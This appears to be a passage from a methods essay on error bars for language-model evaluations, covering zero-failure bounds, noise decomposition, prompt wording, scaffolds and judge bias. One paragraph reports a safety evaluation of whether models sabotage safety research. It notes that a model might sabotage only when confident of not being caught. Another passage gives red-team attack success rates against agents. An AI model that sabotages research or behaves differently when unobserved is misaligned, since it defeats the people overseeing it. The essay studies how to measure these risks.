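In a safety test, a result at the very end of the scale is what the developers hope for. Suppose they give the checkpoint 300 prompts that ask for dangerous instructions, and it refuses every time. The normal formula gives a harmful-answer rate of 0% ± 0. A simple calculation shows what the result can really rule out:

1. If the true rate of harmful answers is r, a single trial is clean with probability 1 − r.
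2. If the trials are independent, all n are clean with probability (1 − r)ⁿ.
3. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which a clean run would have a probability of only 5%, so (1 − r)ⁿ = 0.05.
4. Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − r) = −3.0. For small r, ln(1 − r) is close to −r, so r ≈ 3/n.

This is the rule of three. For 300 trials the bound is 1% (0.99% without the approximation). A checkpoint that gave a harmful answer to one prompt in a hundred would still have about a 5% chance of passing all 300 trials. The rule is well known in medicine, where a small study may have no cases of a rare complication. According to *Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities, with application to sequential sampling design* (2026), Hanley and Lippman-Hand stressed in 1983 that observing no events doesn't justify concluding that the risk is zero.

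The rule of three is a one-sided Clopper–Pearson bound, which puts the whole 5% on one side. The ordinary two-sided interval puts only 2.5% there, which changes the 3 to 3.7 and raises the upper end to 1.2%. Either convention is fine if it is named in the caption. The lower end is zero in both cases. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) points out that a sample without harmful outputs yields only this trivial lower bound, so the result is compatible with any rate from zero up to the upper bound.

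Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, applied the bound to the sizes of existing safety benchmarks. If a model gives no harmful answers to AdvBench's 520 prompts, the upper bound on its harmful-answer rate is 0.57%. With 2,100 prompts, the bound is 0.14%. These bounds are useful for common failures but weak for rare ones. Suppose training halves a checkpoint's harmful-answer rate from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 2,000. The earlier checkpoint would get through 520 prompts without a harmful answer 59% of the time and the later one 77% of the time, so a run with none is hardly any evidence that the rate fell.

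### What counts as an independent trial

Step 2 of the derivation multiplies probabilities, which is valid only if one trial's result doesn't change the chances in another. If the 300 prompts are 30 requests in ten phrasings each, and the checkpoint always treats the ten phrasings alike, there are only 30 independent trials and the bound is 9.5%. Weaker correlation has a smaller effect. With ten prompts per template and a correlation of 0.1, the design effect is 1.9, so 520 prompts are equivalent to about 274 independent ones and the bound roughly doubles, to 1.1%. Kaur recommends dividing by the design effect only as a first approximation, and modeling the clusters for the published figure.

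*Natural-Language to SysMLv2 Translation via Conformance-Driven Iterative Refinement* (2026) tests software that turns written requirements into formal system models. All 604 cases succeeded, which gives a 95% upper bound of 0.5% on the failure rate. Each case pairs a prompt with one of four language models. If every prompt went to all four, there were only 151 different prompts, and if the models tended to fail on the same prompts, the bound could be as high as 2%.

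Sampling several responses to each prompt raises a similar problem. Anthropic's model card for Claude 2 reported that 4 of 328 prompts had led to a response judged more harmful than a fixed refusal. Kaur computes a Clopper–Pearson interval of 0.33% to 3.09%, where the normal formula would give 0.03% to 2.4%. But Anthropic had sampled five responses to each prompt, so the interval describes the share of prompts that lead to such a response within five samples. A user who sends one prompt and gets one response would care about the share of responses that are harmful by this standard, which can't be calculated from the published numbers.

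Sampling one response per prompt can also miss failures that appear when many people send the same prompt. *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (2026) found that a small Gemma model failed about 5.5% of the time on its test prompts even at temperature 0, which is supposed to remove randomness from word choice. If each response has a 1% chance of failing, the chance of at least one failure in 100 independent responses is 63%.

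### Applying the bound to published zeros

The rule of three requires the number of independent trials, which developers seldom publish. Kaur reviewed nine safety disclosures for leading models and found only one result with an exact numerator and denominator, and none with details of how the trials depended on each other.

The UK AI Security Institute tested whether four models, including GPT-5 and an early version of Claude Opus 4.5, would sabotage safety research, and found no instances (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026, *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*). A second model played the user and could rewind a conversation to try another approach, so one scenario often produced several branches. Branches of the same conversation share their opening, so they are not independent. If 60 scenarios produced 300 branches, all without sabotage, it would be safer to count 60 trials than 300,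 and the upper bound on the sabotage rate would be 4.9% instead of 1%. The bound would also apply only to situations like the ones tested. Souly and colleagues warn that a model might sabotage research only when it was confident of not getting caught, and no number of trials in other situations could rule that out.

Independent trials are even harder to count when attacks are adaptive, meaning the attacker learns from each attempt. According to VentureBeat's *Anthropic vs OpenAI red teaming methods reveal different security priorities*, Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.5 reported a 0% success rate for attacks on the model while it operated a computer with extended thinking, in campaigns of up to 200 attempts. Kaur argues that an adaptive campaign is one trial, however many attempts it contains, because each attempt builds on the last. The upper bound on the chance that a new campaign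 succeeds is then 95% after one failed campaign, 26% after ten and 3% after a hundred. Treating 200 failed attempts as independent trials would instead give an upper bound of 1.5% per attempt.

The same system card's coding results show that attempts can be far from independent. Attackers succeeded 4.7% of the time within one attempt, 33.6% within ten and 63.0% within a hundred. If every attempt had an independent 4.7% chance, the last two figures would be 38% and 99%. Some targets were probably much harder to break than others, so another attempt on a target that had already withstood dozens added little information.

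## How much of the bar comes from the questions and how much from the model's answers?

The error bar from a single run combines data noise and prediction noise. To separate them, the developers have to run the step-40,000 checkpoint on the same 500 questions at least twice. Suppose the score is 70% both times, but 105 questions change from right to wrong or from wrong to right. The developers can use those 105 changes to calculate how much each kind of noise contributes.

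### Splitting the variance

In Miller's notation, a question's score is s_i = x_i + ε_i, the checkpoint's average score on that question plus the luck of one attempt. The luck averages out to zero on every question, easy or hard, so it is uncorrelated with x_i and the two variances add up:

Var(s) = Var(x) + average of Var(ε_i)

This is the law of total variance. Var(x), the data variance, reflects how much the questions differ in difficulty for this checkpoint. The other term, the prediction variance, reflects how much the checkpoint's answers to the same question differ. Dividing each term by n gives its contribution to the squared standard error.

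If the checkpoint gets a question right with probability x, its score on that question has variance x(1 − x). Let p be the average of x over the questions, and m the average of x². Then:

- the data variance is m − p²
- the prediction variance is p − m
- the total is p − p², or p(1 − p)

The m cancels, so the total depends only on the accuracy. A checkpoint that always solves the same 350 questions and never solves the other 150 has only data noise, while one with a 70% chance of solving each question has only prediction noise. If each gets 350 correct answers in a single run, both have the same error bar of ±4.0 points.

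Running the evaluation twice can distinguish these checkpoints. On a question with success probability x, two independent attempts disagree with probability 2x(1 − x), which is twice the prediction variance. The prediction variance is therefore half the share of questions whose result changed. Here the result changed on 105 of 500 questions, a share of 0.21, so the prediction variance is 0.105. The total variance is 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21, so the data variance is also 0.105.

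With several runs, the variance of the questions' average scores overstates the data variance, because it still includes 1/K of the prediction variance when each average is taken over K answers. After five runs, the variance of the checkpoint's question averages would be about 0.126, of which 0.021 is prediction variance. Wang subtracts this part. Adding questions doesn't reduce the bias. When Wang estimated the data noise in the difference between two models on MATH500, with five answers per question, the uncorrected estimate was typically off by 70%, even with 2,000 resampled questions.

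### What repeated answers can remove

Averaging K answers per question divides the prediction variance by K and leaves the data variance alone:

SE = √((data variance + prediction variance/K)/n)

Miller works this out for an eval whose difficulty is evenly spread, meaning that x is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. The average of x is then 1/2 and the average of x² is 1/3. That makes the data variance 1/3 − 1/4 = 1/12, the prediction variance 1/2 − 1/3 = 1/6, and the total 1/4. With K answers per question, the variance relative to a single run is

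(1/12 + 1/(6K)) ÷ 1/4 = (1 + 2/K)/3

For 500 such questions, the 95% intervals are:

| Answers per question | Variance left | Half-width |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | ±4.4 points |
| 2 | 67% | ±3.6 |
| 4 | 50% | ±3.1 |
| 6 | 44% | ±2.9 |
| Unlimited | 33% | ±2.5 |

Asking each question repeatedly can remove at most two thirds of the variance, so the bar never gets shorter than 58% of its original length. Most of the gain comes from the first few repeats. Four answers to each of 500 questions give ±3.1 points, while the same number of answers spread over 2,000 different questions would give ±2.2, because new questions reduce the noise from both the questions and the answers. Repeats make sense mainly when no more questions are available.

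The step-40,000 checkpoint has relatively less prediction noise than Miller's example, so repeated runs would shorten its bar less. Five runs would shorten it from ±4.0 to ±3.1, and no number of runs could bring it below ±2.8.

When a model answers a multiple-choice question with a single letter, the evaluator can remove prediction noise by using the probability the model gives to the correct letter as the score. This takes less compute than repeated sampling, because one pass gives the precision of unlimited repeats. Miller recommends this method where it is possible. It doesn't work when the model reasons in writing before it answers, because the probability of the final letter depends on the reasoning the model happened to produce.

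### Why more answers are not more questions

After ten runs, the developers have 5,000 scores. If they put all of them into the ordinary formula with n = 5,000, they get a half-width of 1.3 points, but the correct value is 3.0 points.

Ten answers to the same question form a cluster, just like ten questions about one passage. The correlation between them is the data variance divided by the total variance, here 0.5. The design effect is 1 + 9 × 0.5 = 5.5, so the 5,000 answers give about as much information as 909 independent ones. Pooling the answers as if they were independent understates the bar more as the number of runs grows. At a hundred runs the pooled bar would be ±0.4 points, while the correct one would still be almost ±2.9.

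Miller's solution is to average the ten scores for each question and apply the ordinary formula to the 500 averages. The variance of those averages already includes the right amount of the prediction noise that remains after averaging, so Wang's correction is unnecessary. A bootstrap also works if it resamples whole questions and keeps all ten answers to each one together.

### How the split varies between evals

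When one model's answers are scored right or wrong, the total variance of its scores can be calculated exactly from its accuracy. Wang found that the total variance of the difference between two models' scores was almost as predictable on most of the evals in a collection covering more than 100,000 pairs of models, although algebra doesn't guarantee this.

Wang explains this by assuming that a model's success probabilities on the questions follow a Beta(p, 1 − p) distribution. This distribution is U-shaped, so the model nearly always solves many of the questions, nearly always fails many others, and solves the rest only some of the time. For a single model, it implies that data noise and prediction noise contribute equally, as in the running example. The distribution fits the results well on the evals Wang examined, though real evals also contain some questions that every model fails.

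The split between prediction noise and data noise is less stable than their total. Wang compared pairs of models on CRUXEval, a test of reasoning about code, at two temperatures. Temperature controls how much randomness there is in the choice of each word. At 0.8 most of the noise was prediction noise, and at 0.2 most of it was data noise, but the total was similar.

In *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, Messing (2026) found that repeating questions helped much less on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge. Differences between questions accounted for about 80% of the variance in the average score. Asking each question three times gave errors 1.6 to 2.4 times as large as using the same budget first for more questions and then for different wordings of the prompt.

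Agents that work through long coding tasks have more prediction noise. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran several agents ten times each on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified. One agent, based on the model DeepSWE-preview, solved 34.4% of the tasks on average, with a standard deviation of 1.5 points between runs. A score of 34.4% on 500 tasks has a total standard error of 2.1 points. The ratio of the squares of these two numbers suggests that prediction noise made up about half of the variance. For an agent based on Devstral-2, which solved 63.5%, the same calculation gives about a quarter. These figures are rough, because ten runs give an imprecise estimate of a standard deviation, but they show why an evaluator shouldn't assume that prediction noise makes up the same share of the variance for different models.

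### Why temperature 0 is no cure

At temperature 0, the model always picks the most probable next word, so in theory it gives the same answer every time and prediction noise disappears. Miller advises against using temperature 0 to try to shorten the bar, unless the evaluator wants to know how the model performs at that temperature.

In a true-or-false eval with evenly spread difficulty and one-word answers, the data variance at temperature 1 is 1/12 and the prediction variance is 1/6, as before. At temperature 0, the model always gets a question right if it had a better than even chance at temperature 1, and otherwise always gets it wrong. The prediction variance falls to zero, but the data variance triples to 1/4. The total variance is 1/4 at both temperatures, so the bar from one run is the same length, but repeated runs can shorten it only at temperature 1.

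Lowering the temperature can also change the score. In Miller's other example, the success probabilities are evenly spread between 1/3 and 1, so the model scores 67% on average at temperature 1. Three quarters of the questions have a success probability above 50%, so the model scores 75% at temperature 0. The data variance rises about fivefold, from 1/27 to 3/16.

With real models the shift can be larger, and it can go the other way. In another set-up that Bjarnason and colleagues tested, DeepSWE-preview solved 31.4% of the tasks at temperature 1 but only 20.4% at temperature 0. Devstral-2 barely changed, from 63.5% at temperature 0.2 to 63.8% at 0. If users will run a checkpoint at temperature 1, a score from temperature 0 could be off by far more than the width of any bar in this example.

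A model's answers often vary between runs even at temperature 0. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a 2025 post by the AI company Thinking Machines, reports sending one prompt, "Tell me about Richard Feynman", to a large Qwen model 1,000 times at temperature 0. The model produced 80 different texts. All 1,000 responses began with the same 102 tokens (words or pieces of words). They first differed at the next token, where 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight gave it as "New York City".

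The cause is rounding. Computers round the result of each addition, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different sum. A server handles requests from many users in batches, and the batch size affects the order of the additions. How busy the server is can therefore change the last digits of the model's token probabilities. According to *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026), this can change which token is chosen when the top two are almost tied. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) found that the variation is negligible for token probabilities close to 0 or 1 and significant for those between 0.2 and 0.8.

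One changed token can change the course of a long task. Bjarnason and colleagues found that two runs of the same agent often diverged within the first few percent of their tokens, and that setting the temperature to 0 never reduced the variation in scores between runs. *WatchPoint* (2026), a web development benchmark, compares a model working alone with the same model helped by a simulated user, who steps in only after a failed first attempt, so the first attempts in the two conditions are repeats. At temperature 0, 113 of 980 tasks changed between pass and fail between the two first attempts. Half of that share, about 0.06, is the prediction variance that temperature 0 was supposed to eliminate.

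Thinking Machines also wrote software that performs the additions in the same order whatever the batch size, and with it all 1,000 texts were identical. In a speed test on a smaller model, an improved version of this software took 42 seconds, compared with 26 for the standard software. That slowdown is reasonable for someone who needs to reproduce a result exactly. Reproducing the result doesn't make the score a better estimate of the checkpoint's skill, because the data noise remains.

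### Benchmark accuracy and generalized accuracy

Whether the error bar should include data noise depends on what the score is meant to estimate. Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), distinguish benchmark accuracy from generalized accuracy. Benchmark accuracy is the model's expected score on the exact questions in the eval, while generalized accuracy is its expected score on the wider population of similar questions.

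For benchmark accuracy, the questions are fixed and only the answers are down to chance. The standard error is √(prediction variance/(nK)), and it goes to zero as the runs accumulate. For generalized accuracy, the questions are a sample, so the data variance has to stay in. After ten runs of the step-40,000 checkpoint, the intervals are very different:

| Calculation | Half-width | Valid for |
|---|---|---|
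| Prediction noise only | ±0.9 points | Benchmark accuracy |
| Ordinary formula on 500 question averages | ±3.0 | Generalized accuracy |
| Ordinary formula on 5,000 pooled answers | ±1.3 | Neither |

The developers could correctly report both 70% ± 0.9 for these 500 questions and 70% ± 3.0 for questions of this kind. If they write only "70% ± 0.9", a reader can't tell which of the two the error bar describes. Generalized accuracy is the better default because most people who look up a checkpoint's score want to know how the checkpoint will do on their own questions. Benchmark accuracy suits a fixed list of tasks, such as 200 forms that a company wants the model to fill in.

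*New Report*, NIST's announcement of the publication, gives an example of evaluators using one interval for both benchmark accuracy and generalized accuracy. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, the ordinary formula gave intervals that were much too wide for benchmark accuracy. The intervals were valid for generalized accuracy, and running more trials per question could narrow them.

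An evaluator with only one run of right-or-wrong scores can't calculate the narrower interval. The ordinary error bar is a safe substitute, because prediction noise can't exceed the total noise.

Keller and colleagues also tried a more elaborate method, the generalized linear mixed model. Such a model typically describes the log-odds of a correct answer as the language model's ability minus the question's difficulty, and treats the difficulties as random draws from a bell curve. They fitted these models to the results of 22 leading language models on three benchmarks: GPQA-Diamond, BIG-Bench Hard and Global-MMLU Lite. On GPQA-Diamond, the estimates of generalized accuracy were similar to those from plain averages, but the intervals were narrower.

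The mixed model gives a narrower interval because it makes more assumptions, including one about how question difficulties are distributed. If the real difficulties are very different from the assumed distribution, the interval may be wrong, and NIST recommends the method only when the model is well specified. For a single checkpoint on 500 questions, I would start with question averages. The mixed model is more attractive when many language models are tested on the same questions, partly because it allows some checks of its assumptions.

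It also gives information that an average can't. On GPQA-Diamond, the estimated difficulties showed that chemistry questions were especially hard for the 22 models, and that the question writers' difficulty labels had little to do with how hard the questions were for the models. In BIG-Bench Hard, a group of models averaged about 83% on both "Penguins in a Table", which asks about small tables of data, and "Formal Fallacies", which asks whether an argument is logically valid. The models answered each table question more consistently, but the table questions varied more in difficulty. On the logic task, more of the variation came from inconsistent answers to the same question, so repeated runs would shorten its error bar more than the table task's, although the scores are nearly equal.

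### Bars that only cover reruns

A common way to get an error bar is to run the eval several times and measure the spread of the scores. This spread includes prediction noise but not data noise. For the step-40,000 checkpoint, run scores would have a standard deviation of about 1.4 points, compared with a total standard error of 2.05 points. If the developers divide by √10 to get the standard error of a ten-run average, they arrive at the ±0.9 for benchmark accuracy.

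The spread of a few run scores is an inefficient way to estimate even the prediction noise. Wang simulated 100 questions with five answers each and estimated the prediction noise first from the five total scores and then from the variation within each question. On the same data, the estimate from total scores had about 500 times the variance, so its typical error was about 22 times as large.

Some prominent evaluations report intervals of this type. Wang criticizes Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of fewer than 100 command-line tasks for agents, for basing its confidence intervals on prediction noise. OpenAI's system card for o3 and o4-mini, two reasoning models released in 2025, reports 95% intervals from a bootstrap that resamples the model's attempts at each problem but keeps the set of problems fixed. The caption on Anthropic's chart quoted earlier, "bootstrap sampling within problems", suggests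 that Anthropic used the same procedure.

OpenAI warns in the system card that the method "can underestimate uncertainty for very small datasets" because it leaves out the variation between problems. It also warns that the intervals can be too tight when a problem's pass rate is near 0% or 100% and there are few attempts, which is why the bootstrap bar for 20 successes out of 20 had zero length.

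The warning about small datasets should also cover large ones. Both kinds of noise shrink with the square root of the number of questions, so leaving out data noise makes the interval too narrow by the same factor on 5,000 questions as on 50, although the missing part is smaller in percentage points on the larger dataset. The same system card describes a cybersecurity test with just two scenarios, in which OpenAI ran 30 attempts per configuration on one and 16 on the other. Those attempts can show how often a model succeeds in these two scenarios, but they provide almost no evidence about how often it would succeed in a third.

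Leelawat and Griffin (2026), in *Watson & Holmes*, include both parts in their error estimate. Their benchmark adapts a detective board game and has 37 questions, with answers graded from 0 to 3. They ran two of their models five times each and calculated the uncertainty of a single-run score:

1. The scores differed between runs with a standard deviation of 0.08.
2. The scores on individual questions had a standard deviation of 0.89. Dividing by √37 gives a standard error of 0.15 for the choice of questions.
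3. Variances add, so the combined standard error is √(0.08² + 0.15²) = 0.17.

A 95% interval around GPT-5's score of 2.10 would be about ±0.33. If it included only run-to-run variation, it would be ±0.16. Averaging five runs reduces the run-to-run standard error from 0.08 to 0.036, but the combined standard error only falls from 0.17 to 0.15.

Adding the two parts is correct if the 0.89 describes differences in the questions' average scores. If it comes from the scores of a single run, it already includes prediction noise, so the sum counts that noise twice and the correct value is 0.15, slightly less than 0.17. A bigger concern is that the 37 questions are clustered because they come from only 11 detective cases, so even 0.17 could be too low.

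Leelawat and Griffin also converted the scores into percentiles of human performance and bootstrapped each source of chance separately. GPT-4.1 scored at the 53rd percentile, with a 95% interval of 45 to 61 when they resampled only the runs and 34 to 71 when they resampled only the questions. The interval widened to 0 to 91 when they resampled the runs, the questions and the human comparison group, which had only five people.

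## Which errors does the usual bar leave out?

The usual error bar leaves out variation caused by the evaluator's choices, as well as variation between training runs. The evaluator chooses how to word the instructions, which parser (software that extracts the final answer from a response) to use and, for open-ended questions, which language model will grade the answers (the judge). A checkpoint that works as an agent also needs a scaffold or harness, which is software that gives it tools, runs its commands and controls when it stops. Other reasonable choices would have given a different score.

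### Why more questions don't help

Suppose the step-40,000 checkpoint's expected score varies across reasonable wordings of the instructions, with a standard deviation of 2 points. The evaluator picks one wording and uses it for all 500 questions. Averaging over the questions partly cancels the differences between easy and hard ones, but it doesn't reduce the effect of the wording, because all the questions share it and effectively form a single cluster.

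The variances add, so as an estimate of the checkpoint's average score over all reasonable wordings, the 70% has a standard error of √(2.05² + 2²) = 2.86 points, not 2.05. Adding questions shrinks only the first part:

| Questions | Usual half-width | Half-width including wording | Real coverage of the usual 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | ±4.0 points | ±5.6 | 84% |
| 5,000 | ±1.3 | ±4.1 | 45% |
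| 50,000 | ±0.4 | ±3.9 | 16% |

The largest eval gives the best estimate in the table but has by far the most misleading error bar. The same arithmetic applies to any judge, parser or scaffold that shifts the average score.

In Messing's simulations, coverage of the usual 95% interval got worse as the number of items grew. On real data, the usual interval had 80% coverage on a safety benchmark and only 49% when judges rated ideology on a five-point scale, while the corrected interval had 93% in both cases. The usual standard error was 43% too small on the safety benchmark and 57% too small on MMLU, so the corrected bars would be about 1.8 and 2.3 times as long.

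### Total evaluation error

Messing calls the combined uncertainty total evaluation error. The calculation uses a mixed model, in which each score is the sum of an overall average and contributions from the item (the question, or the answer being judged), the wording, the temperature and the judge. Further terms cover combinations of these, such as a judge that is unusually strict about one item. Any remaining variation between identical calls is noise.

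Messing treats items and wordings as random factors, because the evaluator could have drawn others from a larger population and wants a conclusion that holds for those too. Temperature and judge are fixed factors, because the evaluator chooses them deliberately and not from any obvious population. The evaluator includes the variance from random factors in the standard error, and for fixed factors reports how much the score changes from one setting to another.

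With one judge and one temperature, and without the smaller temperature terms, the formula reduces to

SE² = item/N + wording/V + (item × wording)/(N × V) + noise/(N × V × R)

Each word stands for a variance, and N, V and R are the numbers of items, wordings and repeats. The second term doesn't contain N, so only more wordings can reduce it. An evaluator who wants to generalize to other judges would also treat judges as random and add a judge term divided by the number of judges.

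A small pilot can estimate the parts if it scores every item under every wording several times:

1. Differences between identical calls show the noise.
2. Differences between the items' averages show the item variance.
3. Differences between the wordings' averages show the wording variance.
4. If a particular item scores higher or lower under one wording than those averages predict, the excess shows the item–wording variance.

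All these averages still contain some noise, so the software estimates the parts jointly rather than one at a time. To find the largest source of error, Messing suggests using at least 30 items, two wordings and three repeats, which takes 180 calls and costs under a dollar. Three wordings and five repeats give usable estimates of the parts, and measuring disagreement between judges requires at least two judges on some of the items. Three wordings are still a tiny sample, so the resulting 95% intervals may cover the true value only 80 to 90% of the time. A bootstrap that simulates new data from the fitted model raises coverage to about 95%.

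Messing applied the method to AILuminate, a safety benchmark. Four models answered 36 prompts, and 141 answers remained after three refusals were removed. Three judges each classified every answer as safe or unsafe eight times under each combination of five instruction wordings and three temperatures. The 50,760 calls cost about $12. The largest source of variance, at 43.9%, was disagreement between the judges about which particular answers were safe. The wording accounted for less than 5%, so on this benchmark adding a second judge helps far more than writing the instructions more carefully.

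These shares depend on the method of calculation and the choice of judges. The 43.9% comes from a model of plain probabilities. When Messing used log-odds instead, the same disagreement made up 87%. In a further check, it made up 60.6% of the variance with three leading commercial judges and 28.3% with three open-weight ones. The judges were a major source of error in every calculation, but a developer can't apply these percentages to another eval.

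### When prompt wording matters more

Other experiments found that the prompt had much larger effects. In *Brittlebench*, Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) altered the questions of eight benchmarks without changing the correct answers, for example by adding typos, stray quotation marks or extra spaces. These changes accounted for about half of the variance in results for most of the open-weight models, and more than a quarter for GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5. A single type of change altered the ranking of six open-weight models in 63% of cases.

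Messing tested paraphrases written by a language model, which may resemble each other more than wordings by different people would, so Messing calls the result a lower bound. Romanou and colleagues tested both paraphrases and word-level changes, such as typos, and paraphrases did little harm in most of their tests. Averaged over six multiple-choice benchmarks, the worst paraphrase lowered Claude Opus 4.5's score by only 0.4 points, while the worst word-level change lowered it by 6.5. GPT-5 was an exception and lost 5.7 points to paraphrases, though it ran with minimal reasoning.

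The altered prompts also went to the judges in the safety experiment but to the models under test in *Brittlebench*. A judge only has to choose a label from a short list, and *JudgeSense* (2026) warns that a judge's sensitivity to wording is a separate question from the tested model's. Even so, in *AgentJudgeBench* (2026), a benchmark of judges for tool-using agents, minor changes to the judge's instructions could shift its agreement with the reference labels by 1 to 5 points. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), one judge preferred the same response under two equivalent prompts on eight of ten questions, and another judge did so on seven. Ten questions are too few for a good estimate, but the result casts doubt on a general rule that wording doesn't affect judges.

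Some apparent sensitivity to prompts comes from the scoring software. Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, tried 12 prompt templates on ARC-Challenge, a multiple-choice science test. When they took the answer option with the highest probability as the model's answer, the accuracy of Gemma 2, a small Google model, ranged from 25% to 90% across templates, with a standard deviation of 28 points. When a judge read the model's written answers instead, the standard deviation was 0.5 points. Automatic scoring can also be stable. On MATH, where the parser recognized equivalent mathematical expressions, scores were about as stable as with a judge. An evaluator who uses answer probabilities to remove prediction noise should check a few templates first, because the shorter error bar may surround a score that mostly reflects the prompt format.

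Romanou and colleagues' "half of the variance" is a share of the variance in single right-or-wrong results. It also includes prediction noise, because they ran each version only once. If a typo turns some answers from right to wrong and others from wrong to right, these changes mostly cancel in the average over many questions. So prompt changes can account for half of the variance in single results without accounting for half of the error in the score.

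A small share of the variance in single answers can also be a large share of the error in the mean. In the example with 500 questions, a 2-point standard deviation between wordings contributes only 0.2% of the variance in single answers but almost half of the squared standard error of the mean. This is because averaging divides the item variance by 500 but leaves the wording variance unchanged. Evaluators therefore need to know how many points the average score moves between wordings.

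### Agent software

A factor that explains little of the variance between runs can still shift a score by more than its standard error. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) tested three open-weight models on 642 coding tasks with three scaffolds. The scaffold explained only 0.3% of the variance in whether a run solved its task, while the task explained 32%. If about half the runs succeeded, 0.3% corresponds to a standard deviation of 2.7 points between scaffolds, which is more than the 2.0-point standard error from 642 independent tasks.

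Larger gaps occur when the scaffolds are less alike. According to *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026), Claude Opus 4.5 scored 45.9% on SWE-bench Pro with a standard scaffold and 55.4% with Claude Code, Anthropic's own coding software. *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* (Vats and Golev, 2026) found differences of 0 to 8 points when two models were run with three open-source scaffolds. Most of these differences were within the noise, but the noise was large with 50 tasks. The interval for the 8-point difference ran from 0 to 18 points.

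Adding more tasks wouldn't show which underlying model is better if the ranking depends on the scaffold. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (Hardy, Azam and colleagues, 2026) analyzed 22 agent benchmarks using a reliability coefficient, which is the share of the variation in scores that reflects lasting differences rather than the conditions of the test. Reliability was between 0.94 and 0.99 for complete systems (a particular model with a particular scaffold), but between 0.15 and 0.84 for the underlying models. Even infinitely many similar tasks would have raised the reliability of the model rankings by at most about 0.10, because most benchmarks had results from only two or three scaffolds.

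### When the judge is biased

Using several judges reduces the error from picking an unusual one, but all of them may share a bias. If three judges all favor long answers, averaging their ratings doesn't remove that bias. An interval computed from the ratings can't reveal it either, because the interval measures only how much the average rating might change with different questions.

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, describe a right-or-wrong judge by its sensitivity, the share of correct answers it accepts, and its specificity, the share of wrong answers it rejects. If the true accuracy is θ, the expected score is

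judged score = θ × sensitivity + (1 − θ) × (1 − specificity)

In their example, the judge accepts 90% of correct answers and rejects 70% of wrong ones. A checkpoint with a true accuracy of 60% then gets a judged score of 66%, with 54 points from correct answers and 12 from wrong answers the judge accepts. That score is too high, but at a true accuracy of 90% the judged score is 84%, which is too low. The two kinds of mistake cancel out only at a true accuracy of 75%. The judge also makes progress look smaller. If training raises the true accuracy from 60% to 70%, the judged score rises only from 66% to 72%.

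Suppose this judge grades the checkpoint's answers to 500 open-ended questions and accepts 330 of them. The usual interval is 66% ± 4.2 points, which excludes the true score of 60%. With 50,000 questions and the same acceptance rate, the interval would be 66% ± 0.4 points and would miss the true score by far more than its width.

A small set of human grades can correct the judge's bias. People grade 100 of the 500 answers, chosen at random, and mark 60 as correct. The judge accepted 66 of the same 100, including 54 of the 60 correct answers and 12 of the other 40, so its score on this sample was 6 points too high. Subtracting 6 points from its 66% score on all 500 answers gives 60%. This is the basic idea of prediction-powered inference, the method that Arawjo built into evalstats. A refined version gives the judge's ratings less weight when they match the human grades less closely.

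The new interval also has to include the uncertainty in the 6-point correction. Arawjo gives a formula for the number of human grades that would be equally precise on their own:

effective labels = L/(1 − ρ²(1 − L/N))

Here L is the number of human grades, N is the number of answers, and ρ is the correlation between the human and judge grades. In the example ρ² is 0.385, so 100 human grades are worth about 145.

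| Basis of the score | Estimate | 95% half-width |
|---|---|---|
| Judge's 500 ratings, uncorrected | 66% | ±4.2 points |
| 100 human grades alone | 60% | ±9.6 |
| Human grades and judge's ratings combined | 60% | ±8.0 |

The corrected interval is almost twice as long as the uncorrected one, and only slightly shorter than the interval from the human grades alone. Arawjo considers a judge worthwhile when ρ² is at least 0.4 and not worth using below about 0.2; the value here is just under 0.4. The recommended minimum is 30 human grades for each model or condition. These grades have to come from a random sample, and they can't be ones used to tune the judge's instructions, because the judge would then look more accurate on them than it is on the rest.

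High agreement with human graders doesn't remove the need for a correction. Arawjo averaged the ratings of six judges on 860 student essays about four topics. On a sample of 120 essays, the average had a kappa of 0.66 with human raters, which is conventionally called "substantial" agreement beyond chance. The judges' ratings showed a difference between topics that chance would produce about once in 5,000 times, but neither the human scores for all the essays nor the corrected analysis showed a significant difference. In Arawjo's simulations with five-point ratings, false findings were most common when agreement was between 0.80 and 0.90 on several standard measures. A judge with little random noise gives narrow intervals, which make even a small bias look significant.

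Someone tracking a training run would rather not pay for new human grades at every checkpoint. Lee and colleagues' method seems to offer a way out. It estimates sensitivity and specificity from a graded set and solves the equation above for θ:

θ = (judged score + specificity − 1)/(sensitivity + specificity − 1)

This can be inefficient for a single checkpoint. If the 100 human grades came from a separate set of answers, the interval in the example would be about ±14 points, wider than the interval from the human grades alone. But the same two error rates can correct the scores of any number of checkpoints, as long as the judge makes mistakes at the same rates on all of them.

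*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows that this condition can fail badly. The denominator of the formula is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one whose verdicts are unrelated to the truth. On a set of biology questions, the same judge's denominator was 0.38 for answers from one model and 0.09 for answers from another. A correction that applied the judge's error rates on one model's answers to both models could make the better model look clearly worse. Two checkpoints from the same training run are probably more alike than those two models, but their answers may still grow longer or more confident during training, and such changes can sway a judge. Grading a fresh random sample of answers from an early and a late checkpoint would show whether the error rates have changed.

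### Are the judge and the prompt part of the eval?

One could object that a fixed prompt and judge are part of the eval's definition. *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* (2026) similarly treats a restructured judge prompt as a new measuring instrument. A different result from a new instrument doesn't show that the first result was wrong.

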